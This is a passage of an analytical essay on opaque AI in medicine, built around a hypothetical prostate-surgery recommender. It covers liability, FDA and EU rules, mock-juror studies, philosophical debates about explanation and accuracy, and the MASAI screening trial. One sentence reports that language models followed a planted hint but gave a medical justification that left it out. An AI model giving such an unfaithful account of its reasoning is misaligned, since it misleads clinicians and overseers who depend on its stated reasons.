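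Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, both about credit checks, complicate this. In 2023 the court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A patient whose physician always followed the software might argue the same about its recommendations, although refusing a loan is very different from recommending an operation that the patient can decline.

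In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court considered what a meaningful explanation would contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how her data had been used, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her the extent to which different data would have changed the result. The physician who entered a lower PSA value and ran the program again could give her patient roughly that kind of explanation.

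## Who answers for the decision

Suppose the prostate patient has the operation and it leaves him incontinent. The laboratory then examines the prostate and finds a small, slow-growing tumour that would almost certainly never have spread. He wants an explanation, someone to take the blame, and compensation for the harm.

### Reasons, blame and compensation

People use "accountability" for all three. In the Oxford thesis *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra complains that writers who say opaque AI undermines accountability usually don't define the word. The distinction matters because a missing explanation affects some kinds of accountability more than others.

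The physician explains why she recommended surgery. Others then decide whether she deserves blame by comparing her conduct and reasons with a standard, such as what a competent physician would have done. In most countries, an injured patient must prove negligence to get compensation, but New Zealand and Sweden have schemes that pay injured patients regardless of fault.

When a model is opaque, no one can give its reasons for a recommendation. This can make blame harder to assign, because part of what led to the decision is hidden. It need not affect compensation if the law doesn't tie payment to fault.

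### What each party can show

The surgeon can show that he removed the prostate competently and that incontinence is a known complication. The software has no bearing on either point, so the dispute is about the recommendation.

The physician who recommended surgery can show that it is an accepted treatment, that she warned the patient about incontinence, and that the program recommended it. She also has his scan and biopsy report. But if she wrote in her notes that she favoured surveillance until she saw the program's output, she cannot present the scan as her reason for recommending surgery.

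The hospital can produce its contract with the developer, its instructions to staff and the results of any tests it ran on local patients. If it never ran such tests, that will count against it. The hospital may also have a log of what the program received and returned that day. Developers update their software, so running the man's record through this year's version might produce different advice.

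The developer can describe the training data, the test results and its reasons for setting the cut-off at 0.6. If it kept the old version, it can run the man's record again and change one detail at a time. It can also calculate feature scores, but the patient's expert could reply that these may not reflect how the model works and that another method might give different scores. Even a fully cooperative developer may be unable to say why the model rated this man as high-risk.

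### What the patient has to prove

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that a patient claiming malpractice in the United States or Germany must prove three main elements: the doctor owed the patient a duty of care, the doctor breached it, and the breach caused the patient's injury. American lay juries usually decide between experts hired by each side, while German judges appoint an independent expert, whose opinion is often decisive.

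It is easy to show that the physician owed the patient a duty of care, but hard to show that she breached it. Surgery and surveillance are both accepted treatments for many prostate cancers, so an expert could testify that a careful physician might have recommended surgery, whatever this physician's reasons were. English courts traditionally apply the *Bolam* test, under which a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts. The patient might do better to challenge how she used the program, arguing that no careful physician would set aside her own reading of a biopsy in favor of software her hospital had never tested.

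Her notes would help him prove causation, because they show that she would have advised surveillance if she had not used the program. He would still have to persuade the court that he would have followed that advice.

A claim against the developer is hard for a different reason, because one unnecessary operation does not prove that the program is defective. In the clinic described earlier, half the men the program flagged did not have aggressive cancer, even though its sensitivity and specificity were as advertised. If the model is opaque, the patient's expert cannot identify the step where it went wrong in the patient's case, or show that it went wrong at all.

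Some faults, however, can be found without seeing inside the program. An expert could discover that its scores were too high at the clinic because aggressive cancer was far rarer there than in the developers' test, and could then ask why the hospital had not recalibrated it. A mistyped tumour size would also be easy to find. Showing that the program had relied on a quirk of record-keeping would be much harder, because someone would have to suspect the quirk and then test for it on many patients' records.

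A lawyer for the patient would probably begin by asking for documents rather than for the model's reasons. At this stage, a company keeping its test results secret could hurt the case more than not knowing how the model reached its recommendation, but a court can order the company to hand those results over.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Courts have decided too few negligence cases about medical AI to show how they will treat these arguments, so researchers have asked people to judge invented cases. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes a woman with ovarian cancer whose physician consulted the hospital's usual AI system about her chemotherapy. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large. In some versions the physician followed the advice, and in others the physician chose the other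 dose. The treatment harmed her in every version. About 1,350 American adults rated whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with 7 as the most favourable rating.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts.

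| AI's advice and physician's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the figure of 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint on a seven-point scale.)

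All four groups judged a physician who followed advice to give the standard dose more favourably than one who rejected it. When the advice was nonstandard, people in the first experiment rated following it slightly better than rejecting it, and in the later experiments the difference was too small to matter. These results do not support the warning from legal scholars, including Price and Cohen, that malpractice law might discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice because the law tends to favour standard care.

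In every version where the physician followed the advice, it turned out badly. Where she rejected it, she turned down a dose that might have spared the patient. The American participants in 2020 were more forgiving when she followed bad advice than when she rejected advice that might have helped, the opposite of what one would expect if they simply distrusted software.

Neither experiment varied whether the AI gave a reason, so we don't know whether a physician who could not explain the advice would have fared worse. The participants also heard no expert witnesses, and they knew the system was in routine use. The prostate case also differs in that both of the physician's options were standard care.

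Radiologists worry that the software may flag something they decide is harmless. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a sign of disease in the chest. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, people were less likely to hold the radiologist liable when the AI had also missed the problem than when it had found it. Telling them how often the AI made errors also reduced the blame. An error rate from past cases could therefore help a doctor's defence even though she could not have used it to decide whether to believe the AI about this patient.

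In a follow-up the same team published in March 2026, 282 people read about a radiologist who overlooked a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought he had failed in his duty of care when he had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. The figure fell to 53% when he had also read the scan before seeing that result. He reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, so a hospital might reduce its legal risk by requiring two readings, whether or not the extra reading catches more bleeds.

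Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, thinks radiologists now risk too much by disagreeing with AI, because the disagreement can count against them in court if they turn out to be wrong. He expects them to respond by ordering more follow-up tests, which patients then have to undergo. An explanation from the AI could help a careful radiologist if it let him record exactly why he thought the AI was mistaken, since without one he can record only that he disagreed.

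### When US software escapes device regulation

A patient who may never be able to show what went wrong depends heavily on someone having checked the program beforehand. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that recommends treatment. But the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
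2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The fourth condition lets an explanation partly replace regulation, because the FDA does not have to check a product if the physician can check its advice.

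The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), published on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, sets out how the agency interprets these conditions. To meet the fourth, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. They should describe in plain language how they built it, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant details and point out anything missing or unexpected. The agency adds that physicians benefit from seeing how the software's logic applied to the patient, for example how the patient's details matched a guideline's criteria.

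One of the FDA's examples closely resembles the prostate system. A program reads a woman's medical record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the physician receives summary figures on its performance. The FDA says this program fails the fourth condition because the physician does not know enough about which information it uses or how the developers separated training cases from test cases. The physician also has no information about "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

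On this reading, the prostate physician could not independently review a recommendation if all she had was a figure of 40,000 patients and a 90% success rate. The program would therefore be a device, and the FDA as well as the physician would have a role in judging it. The FDA could still authorise an opaque program on evidence of how well it performs.

#### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

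The prostate system's output is also a problem under the third condition. The FDA accepts a list of treatment options, even a ranked one, but does not accept a specific directive. But since January 2026, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The law firm Covington points out that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate".

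The FDA's examples of software it will leave alone include a program that assigns each patient with chronic back pain to a single course, such as conservative treatment or referral to a surgical specialist. That is not very different from choosing between surveillance and surgery for the prostate patient, even though a program that says only "operate" would seem not to qualify when both options are reasonable.

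A program that reported only the man's risk might avoid FDA oversight more easily. In 2022 the FDA said that a risk score for a specific disease was a specific output and so failed the third condition. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA has dropped this statement and now includes several risk scores among its examples of software it will not pursue. One predicts future heart problems from a person's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicted problems within the next 24 hours, it would remain under FDA oversight.

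The FDA treats urgent decisions more strictly because a clinician has too little time to review the advice and is more prone to automation bias. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device, however well its output is explained. The agency used to discuss urgency under the third condition but now considers it under the fourth, as Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirm in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation for the agency. Covington adds that developers still have no definition of an urgent decision.

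#### An explanation too weak to check

Suppose the prostate system's developer wants to avoid regulation as a device. The developer changes the output to a ranked list with surgery first, describes the training data more fully, and adds a panel of feature scores showing that PSA and tumour size mattered most. It then decides the program meets all four conditions. The physician reads the panel, finds it medically sensible and recommends surgery.

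The panel may look plausible even if the variables it shows did not determine the output, and the FDA's recommendations on the fourth condition do not include a test for this. The agency suggests that some developers may need usability testing, but a physician can find a panel clear and easy to use even if it is wrong. The FDA may therefore leave the product unregulated on the assumption that the physician can check its advice, when she cannot. If the operation harms the patient, the developer can point out that it instructed her on the label to use her own judgement.

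The FDA could respond that an explanation panel does not enable independent review if it does not accurately show how the program reached its recommendation, so the program is still a device. That would be a fair reading of the agency's mammogram example, but someone at the agency would have to find out that the panel was inaccurate. Covington observes that the guidance does not directly address how AI products can meet the conditions for not being regulated as devices.

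The FDA also has reason to limit the disclosures it demands. Gonzalez and Newberger describe those it seemed to expect in 2022 as virtually impossible for developers to provide, and the new guidance warns against overloading clinicians with information. But the two lawyers also ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since an unvalidated risk score could mislead a clinician. The repeal of the federal disclosure rule for health record software removes another source of evidence for clinicians.

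### What European law adds

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act probably would not help the prostate patient, because it does not cover software that is high-risk only as a medical device. Where the right does apply, as in emergency triage, the hospital has to explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but it could say that it gave great weight to the program's forecast without saying why the forecast was so high.

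Other parts of the Act are more useful to the physician. Developers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also design the systems so that a person can oversee them, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. These duties apply to many medical devices, but the EU has postponed them until August 2028 for AI in such regulated products. It is also unclear how much developers would have to disclose about an opaque model for it to count as transparent enough.

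The EU Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on automated credit checks, case C-203/22, covers companies that say explaining a decision would reveal a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against those of the person affected. A patient could benefit from this rule only if the AI had effectively made the decision, and the physician would presumably say that she made it herself.

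#### Compensation without the model's reasons

The EU's new Product Liability Directive may help the patient more. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software. A manufacturer must compensate anyone its defective product injures, even if the manufacturer took every care. The patient must still prove that the program was defective and that the defect caused his injury, but the Directive makes this easier in two steps.

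If an injured patient presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. The patient may still find his case excessively difficult to prove because the technology is so complex. In that situation, if he shows that a defect or its link to his injury is likely, the court must presume it. The Directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The developer can try to rebut either presumption.

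In an invented example, a developer advertised that eight in ten men whom its program recommended for surgery would have aggressive cancer. The documents it discloses show that 300 men at the hospital had surgery on the program's advice, and that pathologists found aggressive cancer in only 100 of them. A court might well conclude that the program is probably defective, even though nobody has explained any of its recommendations. The developer would then have to show that the program was sound, and it too would find this harder because the program cannot explain its recommendations. Its best defence might be that the hospital had used the program on the wrong patients.

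Under the Directive, a manufacturer owes the patient just as much when someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. The developer therefore could not reduce what it owes by arguing that the physician should have caught the error. This gives developers a reason to help physicians detect errors instead of only warning them to be careful.

The Directive would not normally cover a program the hospital bought in 2025, which would remain under the older rules from 1985. Even when the Directive applies, one unnecessary operation would not prove that a program was defective. The Directive also does not cover a physician's poor advice or a hospital's failure to test what it buys, so for those the patient would have to bring a negligence claim under national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but dropped it in 2025.

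### Do clinicians take the blame for machines?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the physician's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology, even if the operator had little control over it. In 2024, Tom Lawton and colleagues similarly warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI.

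The prostate physician fits this description because she signed the recommendation, the patient knows her name, and the program is probably labeled as leaving the final decision to her. In most American states, the maker of a prescription drug or device can generally meet its duty to warn by warning the physician instead of the patient. Courts have not settled how far this rule applies to software, but it could put more of the burden on her.

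One reply is that doctors already take responsibility for tools they cannot inspect. A physician who prescribes a drug based on a blood test does not know how the laboratory's analyser works, but she is responsible for ordering a suitable test and for noticing if the result makes no sense. The comparison works well for a program that estimates one quantity, such as tumour size, because she can check the estimate against a scan. It works less well for a program that recommends an operation, because an unnecessary operation can look sensible until a pathologist has examined the tumour.

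The mock-juror experiments also complicate the claim. People were fairly lenient towards physicians who followed AI advice that turned out badly, and harsher towards those who rejected advice to give standard care. This suggests that a physician may best protect herself from blame by deferring to the software, but the patient would then lose the independent judgement she is supposed to provide.

Hospitals can also take on some of the responsibility. They choose the software, decide who may use it and have the records to check its performance, while an individual physician sees only a few of the results. It would be reasonable to hold the physician responsible for ignoring a laboratory's correction to the patient's PSA result, and the hospital responsible for never testing the program on local patients.

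### When nobody seems to be at fault

Suppose, though, that everyone did their job. The developer tested the program properly, the hospital recalibrated it, and the physician followed sound instructions about when to rely on it. The patient still had an operation he did not need. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias described the problem for learning machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007. The argument has three steps:

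1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they could have foreseen and controlled what caused it.
2. Nobody can foresee or control what a learning system will do in every case.
3. So when such a system causes harm, there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame.

People often control the conditions that make a medical AI program's errors likely. They choose the training data, set the cut-off and decide which patients the program will assess. Even when no one could have predicted that the program would be wrong about a particular patient, the developer and hospital could have known roughly how many patients it would be wrong about. If that number was unreasonably high, they can be to blame for letting physicians use the program.

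Mishra considers a version of the argument that concerns the standard of care. Expert witnesses currently judge a doctor by her medical reasoning, and they may be unable to judge any part of it that took place inside an opaque model. Mishra replies that the profession could adopt a new standard based on performance, such as a rule for how far a physician should revise her own estimate when a program with a known record disagrees with her. Witnesses could then judge whether she had followed the rule without knowing the program's reasons. Mishra accepts that this works only if patients do at least as well under the new rule, which researchers would have to show.

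Such a standard could close some gaps in responsibility and open others. In an invented example, doctors working alone harm ten patients in every thousand, six of them through carelessness. With an opaque program and clear rules for using it, they harm seven, one of them through carelessness. Three fewer patients are harmed, but the number harmed with nobody to blame rises from four to six. Mishra thinks it would be backwards to give up better results to have someone to blame. That seems right about the totals, but he also recognises that the remaining harm might fall more heavily on certain groups of patients. If nearly all of the six were from one ethnic group, few people would accept that it was bad luck.

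Mishra suggests no-fault compensation to ensure that injured patients are at least paid. It could compensate the prostate patient without a dispute over how the model works, and his physician could speak more openly about her part in the decision because she would have less reason to fear a lawsuit. It could also weaken the incentive to be careful, unless developers and hospitals paid more into the scheme when their software did more harm. The patient would still not know why the program had recommended surgery. Unless the scheme's staff compared his case with others, nobody would learn whether the program was making the same mistake about other men.

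## Whether proven accuracy can replace an explanation

An investigator could learn whether the prostate program's advice was good, without explaining any of it, by comparing it with what later happened to several hundred men. If the advice proved very good, a physician might reasonably wonder why she also needed an explanation. Alex John London thinks that she often doesn't, and that insisting on one can lead to deaths.

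### The argument from aspirin and lithium

London made his case in 2019. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Doctors often use treatments that work without knowing why they work.
2. Plausible theories about why a treatment should work have led doctors to harm patients.
3. So where people understand the causes of disease poorly, as in much of medicine, careful testing is a better guide than explanation.
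4. Choosing a less accurate system because people can understand it leads to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.
5. Therefore regulators should not require all medical AI to be explainable. They should restrict each system to the tasks at which it has proved accurate.

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Psychiatrists have used lithium for longer than most other mood stabilisers, and they are still unsure why it works.

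Radical mastectomy shows how a theory can harm patients. Surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the armpit lymph nodes because they believed that taking out more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. In 1971, Bernard Fisher and colleagues began a US trial that randomly assigned women to this operation or to less extensive treatment. After 25 years they found no significant difference in survival. London also points out that about half the drugs that reach the last stage of testing fail, although their developers had a theory about why each would work.

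These examples show that a good explanation can't replace a test, but not that an explanation adds nothing once a test has been done. The surgeons went wrong by trusting their theory for decades before testing it. A surgeon with both a theory and a trial would have been better off than one with either alone. In the pneumonia research, doctors used their medical knowledge to catch an error about asthma that an ordinary accuracy test would have missed.

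A hospital has to choose between proven accuracy and an explanation only if the explainable system is less accurate. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", which is fair if the simpler models make more mistakes. But Cynthia Rudin's work suggests that simple models are often as accurate as opaque ones on data such as age and blood test results, the kind of data the prostate program uses. London's argument is stronger for a program that reads scans.

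### Reliability as a reason to believe

Even if London is right about policy, the physician needs some reason to believe what the program tells her about this man. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that the program's reliability can be that reason. They draw on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, people can know that it is raining by looking out of the window, even if they don't know how eyesight works.

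In their example, a program calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if the program is reliable, and they can judge its reliability from four kinds of evidence:

- comparisons of its results with known solutions and with experimental data
- checks on whether a result reflects something real or an artefact of the model
- the record of earlier successes and failures with such systems
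- the judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that a post hoc explanation can replace this evidence. If a second program explains the first, the physician needs a reason to trust the second, which may be just as opaque. They still count transparency as one more sign of reliability.

On this view, it is hard to decide which process has to be reliable. The prostate program might be right about 90% of all men, 75% of men whose physician disagrees with it, and 60% of men over 80. If a man over 80 has a physician who disagrees with the program, all three figures describe the process that produced his advice. Philosophers call this the generality problem, which is the reference class problem in another form. Knowing why the program flagged this man would give the physician some help in choosing among the figures.

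Durán and Jongsma also concede that being justified in believing a result does not justify acting on it. They imagine a reliable program that predicts which premature babies will develop sepsis. Some doctors would give a high-risk baby antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups believe the prediction and are trying to be safe. In the prostate case, the program's reliability could justify the physician's belief that the man's cancer is probably aggressive, but she and the patient would still have to decide whether to operate.

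The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi, with Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, reached a similar view of explanations by a different route. In a 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, they argued that current explanation methods can help developers find faults and describe roughly how a system behaves overall, but cannot reassure a doctor that a particular output is right. People have to interpret a heat map, and they tend to assume that the system relied on what they would have looked for themselves. The researchers recommended thorough validation, including on patients from other places, as a more direct way to establish that a system is safe.

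Later experiments on clinicians mostly support their doubts about heat maps. But validation cannot show that a particular output is right either. It lets a physician estimate how many of her next hundred patients the AI will get wrong, but not which ones.

### What a doctor knows about lithium

The philosopher Berman Chan objected in 2023 that prescribing lithium is not like following an opaque program. A psychiatrist may not know how lithium acts on the brain, but she knows why she chose it for this patient. She knows that his moods are unstable, that trials found the drug effective, and roughly what ages and kinds of people took part. If he were much older than anyone in the trials, she might choose something else. A doctor who follows an opaque program doesn't know which facts about her patient counted towards the recommendation. Durán and Jongsma also give scanners as an example of something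 doctors use without fully understanding it. Chan replies that the doctor can still point to the tumour in the image.

Chan is right that the two cases differ. Doctors don't know how lithium works, but they do know how removing a prostate works. The prostate patient wants to know why the program chose that operation for him.

London still has a good answer to his reply. The psychiatrist's evidence is mostly figures about other people, such as how many improved and how old they were. The prostate patient also received figures about other people, and they were little use to him. The lithium figures are better because they compare patients who took the drug with patients who didn't. If a trial showed that patients did better when their doctors followed the program, the physician would have the same kind of evidence for following it. London also observes that doctors constantly adjust trial results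 to patients who differ from those in the trial, often without being able to say exactly how.

Chan argues more broadly that doctors cannot care for patients properly without being able to explain their diagnoses and recommendations, for practical as well as moral reasons. A patient may refuse to believe a frightening diagnosis until somebody explains it, or give up a treatment with unpleasant side effects if he doesn't see the point of it. Chan cites research in which patients were more likely to stick to treatment when their doctors answered all their questions. A doctor may also need to know roughly how a treatment works to relieve its side effects without undermining it.

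Most of these benefits come from justifying the treatment, and a doctor can sometimes do that without explaining the program. She can tell a man why surgery might help him and what it involves, and she can treat his incontinence afterwards, whatever software she used. Chan's argument is strongest when the program is her only reason for choosing surgery, because then she has no reason of her own to give him.

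Chan would allow opaque systems in two situations. A doctor may use one as a "co-pilot", much as a writer uses a spellchecker, if she can confirm its suggestion independently. She may also use one for a patient in such a desperate state that he has little to lose. The prostate patient is not desperate, so his physician could act on the recommendation only if she reviewed his scan and biopsy and agreed with it. This is a sensible safeguard, but it rules out acting on the program's recommendation when it is right about something no doctor can see. Chan accepts that such programs are attractive because of this ability, but he thinks good care is worth the loss.

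### From accurate tests to better care

London's critics can also accept that results matter most but deny that accuracy guarantees good results, as Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) do in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. A diagnostic program can improve a patient's health only if a doctor interprets its output and the patient accepts treatment, and either may respond badly. If doctors ignore a program that is right 95% of the time but make good use of one that is right 92% of the time, patients will be better off with the second.

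In some research, people were more prone to reject good advice from an algorithm if they found it opaque. Doctors also don't always want the most accurate program. In interviews with pathologists, some wanted a tool to be as accurate as possible, but others only wanted it to point out suspicious areas that they would examine anyway. One said it "doesn't have to be very accurate". If enough doctors refuse to use opaque systems, developers have a reason to build interpretable ones, even if the refusal is mere prejudice.

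This last point is weaker than the others. If doctors were rejecting a better system out of prejudice, a hospital could train them or show them the results, which would help patients more than using a worse system.

London would agree with much of the rest. He does not think a high score on stored cases is enough, and he calls for trials that compare a system with standard care and measure outcomes that matter to patients. Both sides would therefore judge a system by what happens to patients, but they differ over what to expect when nobody has run such a trial. Hatherley and colleagues show that doctors could do better with a less accurate but interpretable system. The experiments on clinicians give only modest support to the claim that they actually do, because explanations had mixed effects on accuracy.

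### When the physician and the program disagree

An opaque system is hardest to use when it contradicts the doctor. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, describe a doctor who favours one treatment while a highly accurate opaque model recommends another. If she keeps to her own view, she knowingly takes the option that is more likely to be wrong. If she defers to the model, she abandons her judgement without learning what was wrong with it, which they regard as a loss of integrity. They add that she might invent a reason for the model's advice, deceiving both herself and her patient.

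Suppose the prostate physician and the program each judge whether 1,000 men have aggressive cancer, and she is right about 800 of them while the program is right about 900. Relying on her judgment instead of the program's would then mean 100 more errors.

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician right** | 750 | 50 |
| **Physician wrong** | 150 | 50 |

The doctor and the program disagree about 200 men, and the program is right about 150 of them. If she can't tell which cases those are, she should follow the program every time, and she will be right about 900 men overall. But each time she follows it against her own judgment, there is a one in four chance that her judgment was right.

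An explanation would be valuable if it helped her tell the program's mistakes from its correct answers in those 200 cases. If it let her catch 30 of the 50 mistakes but also led her to reject 10 of the 150 correct answers, she would be right about 920 men. If she caught only 10 mistakes and rejected 30 correct answers, she would be right about 880, fewer than if she had always followed the program. The same calculation can be used to decide whether an interpretable program is worth some loss of accuracy. One that is right about 890 men would be the better choice if its explanations let her correct at least 11 more mistakes than she introduced.

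Lim and colleagues believe that doctors can make such gains through critical engagement, by which they mean weighing a model's reasons as they might weigh a colleague's. In their example, a doctor sees that a model recommended a different treatment from hers partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into it, finds that people of that ethnicity are more likely to carry genes for a certain disease, and changes her mind. Another doctor might find that the model gave ethnicity too much weight and reject its advice. Either doctor would know more when she saw her next patient. Lim and colleagues also cite research on cardiac arrest in which a model's explanation drew attention to creatinine, a substance measured in blood tests. Researchers then included it in a new score for deciding whom to treat.

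For this to work, the explanation has to be faithful to the model, and the doctor has to be able to make sense of it. Lim and colleagues require faithfulness but admit that it may be impossible for the most accurate models. One of their examples tests whether a doctor can make sense of an explanation. In it, a model recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy for a man called Hal, partly because he plays badminton. They suggest that badminton might stand for an active way of life, and that his doctor could use it to start a conversation about what he values. But the link might equally be an accident of the data. A doctor who settles on the first reading is filling in the gaps for the model, which Lim and colleagues warn against when they discuss opaque models.

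They argue more convincingly against a proposed shortcut, in which a second program writes medical justifications for whatever the first one recommends. They compare this to a doctor who hires a brilliant speaker to defend all her decisions, including the bad ones. Patients would have no reason to believe the speaker. If the second program defended only good recommendations, it would have to be able to identify them, and the hospital might as well use it to make the recommendations.

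Lim and colleagues think that transparency should count in a system's favour but that greater accuracy can outweigh it. They think this applies especially in an emergency, when nobody has time for critical engagement, but the physician in the prostate case has weeks for it.

### Whether machines face a higher standard

Doctors may also be unable to give the explanations that people demand from software. In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard of transparency, because human decisions are also opaque and people are often wrong about their own reasons.

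In a 1977 study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered when the researchers asked. Language models behaved similarly when they followed a planted hint but gave a medical reason that didn't mention it.

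It would be unfair to reject a program because it cannot accurately explain how it reached its output, while accepting doctors who can't do so either. Durán and Jongsma use this point to argue that a physician can be responsible for using an opaque system, just as she is responsible for her own decisions when she cannot fully trace how she reached them.

Patients don't usually need a doctor to describe her thinking accurately. When a surgeon says that he would operate because the tumour has reached the edge of the prostate, he may be wrong about why he reached that decision. A colleague can still check this on the scan and consider whether it is a good reason to operate, so the surgeon's statement can justify his recommendation even if it doesn't explain how he arrived at it. An opaque program that outputs "surgery recommended" gives no grounds that the colleague could check. A rule that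 every recommendation to operate must come with checkable grounds would treat doctors and programs alike, though doctors could usually meet it more easily.

There are also reasons to be stricter with software than with doctors. A doctor with an odd prejudice about large tumours affects her own patients, and her colleagues probably don't share it, but a program with the same fault repeats it in every hospital that buys it. However, researchers can measure the program's fault by running it on 10,000 old cases in an afternoon, which they could never do with a doctor. London counts this as one of software's main advantages, though it helps only if somebody runs the tests.

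### What the Swedish mammography trial found

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, shows how strong such a test can be. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to this standard reading or to reading supported by a commercial AI program. The program scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. The program also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images, but radiologists decided which women to call back.

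The researchers reported early safety results in 2023 and full detection figures in 2025. The main results, by Jessie Gommers and colleagues, followed in *The Lancet* in January 2026. They concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. A drop in interval cancers would suggest that a program had found dangerous cancers earlier, whereas a rise in detected cancers could come from flagging harmless ones.

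| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using the program found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and raised hardly any more false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but that difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The result still met the researchers' goal of showing that interval cancers would not rise by more than 20%.

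This is good evidence for London's side, because screening improved without anyone having to explain why the program gave a woman a score of 10. In 2022, Hatherley and colleagues wrote that even the most accurate systems lacked evidence of benefit to patients. The trial largely meets their demand for such evidence, because it tested radiologists and software working together on real women. However, it did not measure deaths, and the extra cancers included 23 that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, some of which might never have caused harm. The trial took place in one country with one program and fairly experienced radiologists, so a hospital elsewhere would still have to check that accuracy had not dropped there.

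Both groups of radiologists in MASAI worked without explanations, so the trial did not test whether explanations are useful. The radiologists could also examine a marked area and judge it themselves, and women they called back had further tests before anyone proposed treatment. The prostate program recommends treatment itself and gives the physician no marked area to check.

### A trial for a surgery recommendation

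A biopsy can usually show whether a mammography program was right about whether a woman has cancer. No test can show whether a program that recommends treatment was right to advise surgery for a particular man, because doctors see only the result of the choice he makes. If he has the operation, for example, they can't learn whether his cancer would have spread without it. A trial would therefore have to compare groups of men whose doctors did and did not use the treatment program.

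A trial of the program would have to count deaths and cancers that spread, but also incontinence, impotence and unnecessary operations. A program that advised surgery for everyone might reduce the spread of cancer and still do more harm than good. Since men value these outcomes differently, researchers should also ask each man beforehand what matters most to him, and later whether he regrets his choice. They would have to wait a long time for results, since even after 15 years ProtecT had not shown a clear difference in deaths between treatments.

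The program would affect only the men whose treatment it changed, so its benefit would be hard to detect. Suppose that, among men about whom the program and the physician disagree, following the program instead of the physician cuts the share with a bad outcome from 20% to 10%. A study of only these men would need about 200 in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the program and the physician disagreed about one man in ten and the study enrolled everybody, the overall difference would shrink to one percentage point. The study would then need about 20,000 men in each group, because detecting a difference one-tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many patients.

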